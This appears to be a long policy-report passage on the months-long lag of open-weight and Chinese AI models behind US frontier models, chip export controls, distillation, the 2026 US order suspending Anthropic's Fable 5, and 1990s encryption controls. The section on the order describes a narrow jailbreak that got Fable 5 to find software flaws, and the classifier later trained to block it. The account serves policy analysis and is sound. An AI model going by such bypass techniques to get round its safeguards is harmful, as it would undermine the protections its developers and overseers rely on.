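CAISI's July assessment likewise found GLM-5.2's cyber ability level with that of a model released four months earlier, in February. In April, the security firm Lyptus Research had estimated that open-weight models lagged the leading closed ones by 5.7 months, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. Lyptus measures ability by how long a task would take a human expert, and it found that the length of the tasks models can manage had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.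 A 5.7-month lag therefore means that open-weight models can manage tasks about half as long as the leading closed models can.

The newest cyber figure comes from Lee and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026). Using a cyber version of Epoch's index, they found that Z.ai's later model, GLM-5.3, was level with the best closed model of six to seven months earlier. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (November 2026) presents this as a gap in intelligence between GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. But Epoch's finding covers only cyber ability, and the six to seven months are counted from when the best closed model had GLM-5.3's score.

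| Date | Measured by | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 to October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | 3 |
| January to September 2025 | AISI, internal tests | Cyber | 6–10 |
| April 2026 | Lyptus Research | Cyber | 5.7 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4, or 6 by the stricter rule |
| July 2026 | CAISI | General | 6 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | Cyber | 4 |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4–7 |
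| October 2026 | Lee and Barry | Cyber | 6–7 |

Only figures from the same source can show a trend, and these conflict. Epoch's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones overall grew by a month, while AISI's estimate of the lag in cyber capabilities shrank by two or three months. After AISI published its result, AiEnsured's chief technology officer told NDTV, in *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, that soon "there won't be a gap at all". Lee and Barry's later figure gives no sign that the gap is about to close, although their method differs from AISI's.

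These numbers cover only abilities that a rival has already matched. If nobody has matched an ability yet, its lag is known only to exceed the time elapsed so far. The hardest abilities probably take longest to match, so averaging only the matched ones understates the lag. AISI warns that its figures do not predict whether open-weight models will reproduce the large jumps in cyber ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. In CAISI's July tests of building attacks on browser software, Mythos Preview scored 57 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent. In a later joint test by AISI and CAISI, Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but stayed far behind the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

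A model can be far behind the leaders and still be good enough to do harm. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Because a foreign model can already carry out this attack, restricting a stronger American model would not take the ability away from anyone who has downloaded GLM-5.3.

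### The lag for a good-enough substitute

Commercial buyers care whether a model can do their work at an acceptable price. For an undemanding job, a suitable foreign model may have been on sale before the restricted one existed, so the lag can be negative. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks from which Anthropic earns its money. By contrast, they say, nobody used DeepSeek's celebrated R1 model of January 2025 for economically valuable work. They also warn against measuring all models with a single set of benchmarks, because every benchmark belongs to a particular era.

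Whether a substitute is good enough depends on the length of the job. The Brazilian magazine Exame's *Modelos chineses reduzem distância para os EUA ao menor nível histórico* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 81 on a test of command-line work, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 85. On long programming projects, it scored 13 to Claude's 26. A company that needs small scripts could switch to GLM-5.2 and hardly notice, but it would notice the difference if it handed over entire projects.

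A low price can partly make up for a model's weakness, because a buyer can run it many times and keep the best result. In AISI's tests, a full attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so a buyer could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the cost of one Claude run. This works if the cheaper model can sometimes do the task and a good result is easy to recognise, as with a program that must pass a set of tests.

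The two lags affect different parts of the break-even formula. The security benefit would last until foreign developers matched the dangerous ability, but the business losses would begin as soon as a good-enough substitute appeared.

### How rivals catch up

A follower has an easier task than the leader because it knows that the result is possible and often has a good idea of the method. Much of that knowledge is public. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design used in nearly all large language models, and developers still learn from each other's papers and from open-weight models. Restricting access to a model does not affect any of this.

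Chinese developers also do their own research. Moonshot attributes the performance of Kimi K3 to original changes in its architecture, the arrangement of the calculations inside the model. Z.ai says that a new design lets its GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, perform as well as models with two to three trillion. Both companies have an interest in making such claims, but Epoch's estimates of training compute broadly support them. Kimi K2.5 took about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and GPT-5 about 6.6 × 10²⁵, or about eleven times as many. Kimi K2.5 appeared less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower on the ECI. Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

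Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, saves compute, so training a model cheaply does not prove that its developer invented a better method. The stronger model's developer has already done the research and the trial and error that made those answers good.

Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report from late November, gives this figure and says Anthropic attributed the exchanges to Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. If the average answer was 1,000 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word), the answers would total nearly 200 billion tokens. That is far less than the trillions of tokens used in the first stage of training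 a large model, but it is a lot for the later stage that improves the model at particular tasks.

The figure comes from the accuser and covers suspected cases. It doesn't measure how much the answers improved any Chinese model. Moonshot had already denied in July that Kimi K3 owed its performance to distillation. An unnamed person familiar with the matter has since told Reuters that Moonshot is distilling from Google's and Meta's models because data from Anthropic and OpenAI has become harder to get. Even if this is true, Moonshot could still be right that K3's performance did not come from distillation.

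American companies defend themselves by looking for suspicious patterns of use and blocking the accounts involved. They also hide much of a model's reasoning, the text it writes before it answers, which is particularly useful for training another model. OpenAI says it disrupted an attempt to extract this hidden reasoning and linked part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. Moonshot's reported move to Google and Meta shows a limit to these defences, since each company can protect only its own models and a distiller can go to the least careful supplier of a comparable one.

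Stealing a model's weights would be much faster than distilling the model, because the thief would get its full ability at once. The lag would then shrink to the time the theft took, regardless of the thief's research skill. Anthropic's and OpenAI's accusations against Moonshot and Z.ai concern distillation, so the measured lags don't show how quickly a rival could obtain a model by stealing it.

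### The 2026 rule on rented chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) revised those controls a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). In January 2026, its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made some exports easier. BIS had presumed it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 and similar chips, but now agreed to consider each application on its merits. The rule limits shipments of such a product to China and Macau to half of what the seller ships to American users, and requires the buyer to screen for unauthorised remote users.

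A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one in another country. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) acted against such rentals in a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, and also deleted the US control on model weights. According to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the aim is to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the existing chip restrictions.

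A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives covered companies more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A company is covered if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. A chip's total processing performance is roughly its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 has about 16,000 units, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

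A company with 750 H100s cannot quickly train a flagship model. A well-run H100 might perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, so 750 of them would perform 3 × 10¹⁷. At that rate, Epoch's estimate of Kimi K2.5's training compute implies about seven and a half months of continuous training. DeepSeek V4-Pro, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, would take about a year, and GPT-5 would take seven years. The same chips could adapt an existing model much faster or serve it to customers.

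Splitting work between several sites does not necessarily avoid the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold also applies to linked data centres, which share resources and workloads as a single system. Small, unconnected sites may each stay below the threshold, but training one large model across them would be difficult without linking them.

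The rule also covers chips that have already left the United States. If a data centre in Malaysia bought chips for local customers and later wants to rent a large number of them to a Chinese developer, that change of use needs a licence. The same applies if the developer gets access through an intermediary. According to the National Law Review, BIS expects exporters to keep records of how a data centre checks its customers' ownership, and to treat a refusal to provide information as a warning sign. The rule can fail if a Chinese developer rents chips through a company whose owners are hard to trace.

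The US government now requires a licence for exports of advanced chips to five countries where it sees a high risk of diversion (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil). The requirement applies whoever will use the chips, unless the recipient has its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. BIS considers applications under the new rule case by case, so Chinese developers may still obtain some computing power legally. BIS is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could change the threshold or the definition of linked data centres in response.

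The rule relies on America's position in the chip industry and on Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking machines. A country that builds good AI models without similar control over chips could restrict its own models but could not slow its competitors this way.

### Have the rules delayed Chinese models?

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that Z.ai had planned to release its flagship GLM-5.5 in November 2026. The company missed that date. One of the people blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. Z.ai did not immediately comment.

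The chip rule can hardly have caused the November delay, because it took effect on the 19th of that month. Training a model with about three trillion weights, several times as many as GLM-5.4 has, can also easily fall behind schedule without outside interference. Z.ai's source said distillation defences were only part of the cause, and no one, including Reuters, has published evidence showing how large a part.

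For Moonshot, the reported delay is still a forecast. It released Kimi K2 in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026, so at that pace Kimi K4 would be due around January 2027. A Reuters source who knows the company's operations estimates that K4 could slip to mid-2027. The source also says Moonshot expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, because it could not find enough in China to replace it.

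Moonshot had not lost all access when Reuters published this. Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. BIS guidance from 1 December set the deadline at 17 February 2027, according to the US broadcaster VOA. Existing arrangements can continue until then, and BIS may license some of them afterwards.

The rule seems to have affected new deals. The Information reported that Moonshot dropped a $150 million agreement to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, and the Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four listed countries in South-East Asia. Moonshot has reportedly also looked for capacity in Europe. The same threshold applies there, so moving would help only if Moonshot got a licence, kept its contracts small, or found a supplier that failed to identify its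 customer.

If K4 does take a year, Moonshot's average lag could grow considerably. In the earlier example of a model that starts four months behind, the average lag is seven months if the successor takes six months to arrive, and ten months if it takes twelve. But DeepSeek or Alibaba could release a model in the meantime, which would make China's lag behind the United States smaller than Moonshot's.

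### Do chip controls lengthen the lag?

Supporters of chip controls can point to the difficulties Chinese developers face. Paul Triolo of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that China's chip industry still struggles to supply enough capacity for training. He said Moonshot and Alibaba rely particularly on overseas data centres with advanced Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT has a peak of 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin, depending on the type of work. The Huawei chip also has half the memory. China could compensate by using many more chips, but it would have to manufacture and power them, and keep them working together for months at a time.

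Critics of chip controls respond that scarcity has led Chinese developers to use computing power more efficiently and given them a reason to buy Chinese chips. Bloomberg Intelligence, quoted by Exame, says American companies used their Nvidia chips to increase performance at a higher cost, while Chinese companies, restricted by export controls, worked on a smaller scale and more efficiently. Its analysts do not claim to know which approach will produce better results. DeepSeek is adapting its software to Huawei's chips, and Z.ai also works with Huawei.

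The Chinese government also wants companies to switch from Nvidia to domestic chips. It discouraged them from buying Nvidia's H200 even after Washington had made sales easier. If Beijing prefers that its companies use a weaker domestic chip, relaxing American controls may not keep them dependent on Nvidia, and those controls cannot be the only cause of the move to Huawei.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told VOA that he expects the gap between American and Chinese models to widen in the near term, but that the switch to domestic chips could later make the Chinese industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Controls with this effect would help a government that needs a year to repair its networks, but a government that hopes to keep its lead for ten years might come to regret them.

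The record since 2022 rules out only the strongest claims about chip controls. They did not keep Chinese developers years behind, since CAISI and AISI measured lags of between four and seven months for GLM-5.2 in July 2026. They also did not drive China into the lead. But nobody knows what the lag would have been without them. It might have been zero if Chinese developers had been able to combine their efficient methods with as many chips as their American rivals, or much the same if they had had less reason to develop those methods. The controls also never fully cut off the companies they were meant to restrict, which could still rent chips, so their effect is even harder to judge.

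Recent signs of a widening gap are also inconclusive. In June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) recorded scores of 60 for Claude Fable 5 and 51 for GLM-5.2 on an index from the research firm Artificial Analysis. In November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The gap appears to have doubled from 9 points to 18, but Artificial Analysis changed its tests in the meantime. The gap would also have grown if American developers had sped up while Chinese developers kept their old pace. Tom's Hardware projected from these developments that the lag could reach nine months, but no one has yet measured a general lag of that length on public benchmarks.

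The next year should allow a better test, because chip controls and distillation defences should affect different releases. Chan explains that distilled answers mainly help in post-training, the stage that refines a model for particular tasks, so losing them should slow the smaller updates between flagship models. Limits on rented chips should instead slow the large training runs that produce the flagships.

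Losing rented chips and losing access to American models' answers should also affect different companies. If rented chips matter most, Moonshot and Alibaba should fall behind after February 2027, while DeepSeek and Z.ai, which have worked more with Huawei, should fall behind less. If distillation matters most, companies that relied on American models' answers should slow down wherever their chips are. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether Chinese hardware can sustain long training runs. If a Chinese flagship model trained entirely on domestic chips were only a few months behind the best American models, that would be strong evidence that chip controls can no longer do much to delay foreign developers in matching a restricted American model.

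## What happened when the United States restricted access to its own models?

The US government first placed AI models under export control in January 2025, through the AI Diffusion Rule, but never enforced the control. Its next attempt, the June 2026 order to Anthropic, cut off customers worldwide from two models and lasted 18 days. While the order was in force, the White House also persuaded OpenAI to hold back its newest models. Developers in China, Brazil and Japan advertised alternatives within three weeks, but it is much less clear whether customers adopted them.

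### The control on model weights

The Diffusion Rule added entry 4E091 to the list of items that may need an export licence. The entry covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). This threshold is high enough that Epoch's rough estimate for GPT-5 falls below it, and Moonshot would have needed about 17 times as much compute for Kimi K2.5 to reach it.

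The entry exempted open-weight models and any closed model less powerful than the most advanced open-weight one. According to National Law Review, the rule measured power in training operations, so the threshold would rise as developers published larger models. If a company in any country had published an open-weight model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, an American company could have exported the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ without a licence. A developer could also train an open-weight model further without bringing it under the controls, as long as the extra training used no more than 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open-weight model had needed, whichever was higher.

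This came close to the rolling restriction in the break-even model, which ends for each AI model once a substitute appears. But compute is a poor measure of whether a substitute has appeared. Kimi K2.5 showed that an efficient Chinese model can nearly match an American one with far less compute, so a substitute can appear without raising the threshold.

The control placed few limits on American developers. A company headquartered in the United States or certain allied countries could send its weights anywhere except to countries under an arms embargo, as long as it met security conditions for storing them. The same rule limited chips much more strictly, giving many countries a fixed allocation, and BIS dropped both parts together.

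BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision by GAO, Congress's audit office, concluded that this announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS did not remove entry 4E091 until 19 November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The entry was therefore still on the list when Commerce acted against Anthropic in June 2026, but it would have been of little use because Anthropic's foreign customers never receive the weights. Commerce instead tried to control the use of the models, with no exception for allies.

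### From launch to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, CNN) describes it as a version of Mythos, the company's most advanced model, with extra safeguards that made it suitable for the public. Anthropic had held Mythos back from wide release because of its hacking ability, and its successor, Mythos 5, was also restricted to selected users. In the weeks before Fable's launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and several private organisations helped with thousands of hours of attempts to get round its safeguards. The US government then approved the release, according to an anonymous person close to the company quoted in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

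At 5:21 p.m. in Washington on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter as requiring a licence before Anthropic transferred either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties for breaches. The letter made no exception for Anthropic's foreign employees or for allied governments, so it also shut out AISI, which had just helped to test the model.

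Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026). The rule was meant to exclude foreigners, but the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. It switched off both models for everyone that evening, including Americans, and kept selling its older models. The short deadline was part of the reason Americans lost access, since a company with several months to prepare could ask customers for identity documents, although many would object.

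### How dangerous was the bypass?

The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. They had found a jailbreak, a way to get a model to do something its safeguards should prevent. Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as given by David Sacks, who had previously run AI policy at the White House. Sacks said the technique was enough to make a cyberweapon work, and that the administration asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it. When Anthropic refused, he said, the government reluctantly turned to export controls. Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries of concern would get hold of the models.

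Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a much smaller problem. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular program and fix its flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. Anthropic distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which get round a safeguard in particular circumstances, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of forbidden abilities. No tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. Every model has narrow ones, so Anthropic argued that recalling models over them would stop nearly all releases.

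The two sides were partly addressing different questions. Anthropic described what the jailbreak had produced so far, while officials worried about what more skilled users might get from it, since Fable 5 shares its underlying abilities with Mythos. Those abilities far exceed those of Chinese models, as CAISI's browser tests showed even for the older Mythos Preview. If the jailbreak gave access to all of them, a hostile intelligence service had a great deal to gain from Fable 5. But if it gave access only to what GPT-5.5 already did for anyone who asked, the order kept nothing from such a service, which could use GPT-5.5 instead, an American model that Commerce had left on sale.

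The public evidence supports Anthropic's position on the example the Amazon researchers demonstrated. By 14 June, more than 80 security executives and experts, including some from Nvidia and Adobe, had signed a letter asking the government to lift the restrictions. Officials had disclosed no specific threat, according to an Atlantic Council account written after the models returned. S&P Global (2026) reported in July that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". But when a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he answered that such assessments were the job of CAISI, another part of the Commerce Department. He also confirmed that no other department had reviewed the order, and said the law did not require such a review. Officials would have had good reason not to publish a working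 attack technique, so their silence is only weak evidence that the danger was small.

Bad relations between the government and Anthropic make the order harder to interpret. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and in March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. At first, the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities, which would support the suspicion that it was punishing Anthropic. But within two weeks it had asked OpenAI to limit a release for security reasons. That makes punishment less likely to be the whole explanation, though a desire to punish Anthropic may still have influenced how harshly Commerce treated the company.

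### Is a prompt an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An expert consulted by Reuters said Commerce had never used it. The second lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in listed countries, which include China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the fear of those services had a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using it to justify controls on every foreign person in every country.

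Both powers apply only if something is exported, and it is unclear whether API access counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that BIS wrote in 2016 that potential access to a technology does not release it. BIS had also advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown found all three opinions still on the BIS website after the order.

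Commerce could reply that distillation lets a customer rebuild part of the model from its answers, so access gradually releases the technology. Harvard Law Review's essay compares this with ordinary software. Under the regulations, giving a foreign person in the United States object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though a skilled engineer can slowly and imperfectly reconstruct the source code from it. If sharing object code does not count as releasing the source code, providing an answer should not count as releasing the model just because distillation is possible. The comparison is less convincing if distillation is much more practical than reverse engineering, as the scale of Anthropic's own accusations against Chinese developers suggests.

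Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, raised these objections in federal court. Its complaint, filed on 23 June, asked the judge to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026). The company dropped the case after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the court did not rule on whether Commerce had exceeded its powers.

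The dispute has since spread to rented chips. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority over remote use. Congress still had not passed the act when BIS issued its November rule, and WilmerHale doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule. A developer that challenged another order like the one of 12 June might therefore win. But Anthropic obeyed that order within hours, and a court victory months later would have been little use to a company whose best models were off the market in the meantime.

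### The return of the models, and the limits on GPT-5.6

Anthropic's technical staff met officials almost every day after the shutdown. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The approved partners were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model built for the public, stayed unavailable. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards but came back first, probably because the government could vet a short list of organisations but not millions of anonymous users.

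Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 the next day. According to Reuters' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had promised in return to look for security risks in the models and deal with them, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for these and future models. He reserved the right to bring back the requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

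Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, a program that checks requests to the model and blocks suspicious ones. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* claims that the classifier stops the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 percent of the time. When it blocks a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that some users complained within days that Fable 5 had got worse. These complaints don't measure the model's performance, but customers whose harmless requests triggered the classifier would have received answers from a weaker model.

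The reversal was partial: most foreign customers regained the public model but not the stronger Mythos 5, which the agreement allowed Anthropic to offer only to approved US organisations. A private promise replaced the export control on Mythos 5. Unlike a published regulation, it gives other companies little idea of what the government would require of them.

While the order was still in force, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the government's first request to an American developer to restrict a model before release. OpenAI complied on 26 June, releasing a preview to about 20 companies and also announcing that it planned to make the models generally available within weeks. It had expected to stagger the release,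 but not to need government approval for each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

CAISI then tested GPT-5.6, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had lifted the limits by 8 July. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, dated the public release to 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

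This restriction on release kept the models from most Americans as well as from foreigners. OpenAI agreed to it, so it did not depend on a disputed theory of exports, but OpenAI had just seen Commerce shut down a competitor's best models. Kessler made the connection explicit in July, when a congressman asked how the government could make the next developer cooperate with the voluntary testing set up by a June executive order. He replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not cooperate.

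### Did customers leave?

Foreign developers reacted quickly, at least in their advertising. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) lists three responses. On 13 June, the day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights and promoted it as a model that customers anywhere could run on their own hardware. A day later, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. The Japanese company Sakana advertised Fugu Ultra as having "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

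Graylin and Rosenwasser believe that none of this was a coincidence. But training and testing a large model takes time, so Z.ai must have had GLM-5.2 almost ready before Lutnick sent his letter. The order could have affected when Z.ai released the model and how it sold it, and the same is true of Rio's model. Sakana's slogan refers to export controls, which shows that the company expected foreign buyers to be worried, but not that any of them bought Fugu Ultra.

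GLM-5.2 could fully replace Fable 5 only for undemanding work. Customers who lost Fable 5 could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8 or use GPT-5.5, which both remained available worldwide. Either switch was much easier than adopting a Chinese model and would have kept the customer with an American company.

The damage to trust could be greater than the immediate loss of sales. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the order led foreign governments and businesses to see dependence on American AI as a risk. They cite the American defence contractor Palantir, which advised its customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate". Allies complained that the shutdown had weakened their cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

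Graylin and Rosenwasser measure actual use with data from OpenRouter, a service that lets customers send requests to many models. Chinese open-weight models received less than 2 percent of its traffic in late 2024 and about 61 percent of the traffic among its top models in 2026. The second figure counts only the most popular models. The figures also span well over a year, so most of the rise could have taken place before June 2026. Low prices and better Chinese models would explain the rise without any loss of trust. OpenRouter's customers have also chosen a service that makes switching easy, so they may change models more readily than a bank or a hospital would.

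The two authors also point out that Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think build on Qwen. Such projects take months, so they cannot be responses to an order issued less than three weeks before the article appeared. They show that some governments friendly to the United States were already building on Chinese models before it.

Measuring how much switching the order caused would require comparing weekly use before 12 June, during the shutdown and after 1 July, separately for American and foreign customers. Use of Fable 5 would reveal little, because the model had been on sale for only three days and few companies can have built anything important on it. Use of the older Claude models and OpenAI's models, which the order did not cover, would be more informative. If foreign customers had lost trust in American suppliers generally, their use of these models should have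 fallen relative to American customers' use. A spike in downloads of GLM-5.2 would be weaker evidence of switching, since any prominent new model gets one.

Some customers still wanted the American product. Legion went to court to get Fable 5 back. Anthropic has also announced that the Indian company TCS will provide Claude to 50,000 of its employees in 56 countries, but the announcement is undated and concerns Claude in general, so it isn't evidence that TCS chose an American supplier despite the order. Large companies typically sign contracts for a year or more, so many that decided to diversify in June 2026 would not have done so until a contract came up for renewal.

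### Why did Commerce lift the order?

Lutnick said the government lifted the restrictions because the risk had changed. In the statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he based the decision on BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models. The timing is consistent with his explanation, since Anthropic trained its classifier and CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before the model became available again. The government similarly lifted its limits on GPT-5.6 after tests and discussions with the developer's experts.

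The classifier alone was probably not enough. It targets one technique, and Anthropic has said it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak for its models. An official who thought a single bypass could give Russian military intelligence a working cyberweapon should have expected the next bypass to do the same. Anthropic's promises to report malicious activity and cooperate on future models probably mattered more, because they gave the government continuing influence over a company it had been fighting since the spring.

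Domestic pressure may explain why the order was lifted so quickly. Security experts protested within two days, Legion sued on the eleventh day, and the first exemption came three days after the lawsuit. That exemption went to American operators of critical infrastructure, whose loss of access was most embarrassing for a government that wanted to protect American networks. Lifting the order also spared Commerce from defending a weak legal argument in court. This doesn't prove that pressure changed the outcome, because talks with Anthropic were going on at the same time and might have ended just as soon without it.

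Allied pressure appears to have achieved less. Allies regained access to Fable 5 on the same day as everyone else, and Mythos 5, which is more useful for defending networks, remained available only to American organisations.

There is little sign that competition from foreign models forced the reversal. GLM-5.2 was available for 17 of the 18 days that the order lasted. If its release had convinced the White House that restrictions were pointless, the White House probably would not have asked for new limits on GPT-5.6 twelve days later. Fear of future competition is a more plausible cause. Rozenshtein wrote on 15 June that the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban could shake confidence in the American AI industry. The government could have acted on that fear before any customers left, in which case the usage figures would not reflect it.

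The restriction lasted eighteen days, which was too short to test most of the ways competition can undo one. Chinese developers were months behind on cyber ability, so none could have matched Mythos 5 in that time, and researchers do not move to another country that quickly. The order showed that the US government can take a model off the market within hours, and that a rule based on nationality can shut out a country's own citizens if the developer cannot tell them apart from foreigners.

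If the only aim was to delay foreign access, a restriction this short is very unlikely to have been worthwhile. In the break-even example, 0.6 months of protection yields a net benefit of 3.6, compared with a loss of trust of 18. The order would have been worthwhile only if the loss of trust had been less than a fifth of the assumed figure. The formula also leaves out the American customers who lost access to the models, and counting them would lower that threshold further.

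The order looks better as a bargaining tool. Anthropic made commitments that outlast the shutdown, and OpenAI accepted limits without an order. This result depended on how much each day off the market cost an American company, and it made little difference how far behind the Chinese developers were. The government can use the same threat again as long as American developers need customers more than they resent the conditions. But each time it carries out the threat, foreign customers have another reason to look for a supplier whose service Washington cannot stop.

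## Why did US controls on encryption and fast computers give way?

In the 1990s, foreign sellers of encryption advertised, as Sakana later did, that American export controls could not restrict their products. They told customers that buying American meant red tape and weak security. The United States was then restricting exports of strong encryption and fast computers, two technologies in which its companies led the world. It dropped most of its encryption controls in January 2000. It kept some control over computers, but raised the speed threshold for requiring an export licence almost a thousandfold between 1992 and 2002. Foreign competition contributed a good deal to the change on encryption but surprisingly little to the change on computers.

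### Why 40 bits?

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. Until the 1970s its users were mostly soldiers, diplomats and spies, and the United States learned a great deal by reading other countries' messages. The government therefore treated strong encryption as a weapon and put it on the US Munitions List, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Before 1996 the list covered products with keys longer than 40 bits (binary digits), according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*.

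An eavesdropper who knows how a cipher works can try every possible key until the message makes sense, and each additional bit in the key doubles the number of possibilities. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, spent less than $250,000 on a machine that tried about 90 billion keys a second to break the Data Encryption Standard (DES), the US government's 56-bit cipher. The table is based on the assumption that such a machine could test other ciphers just as fast.

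| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ years |

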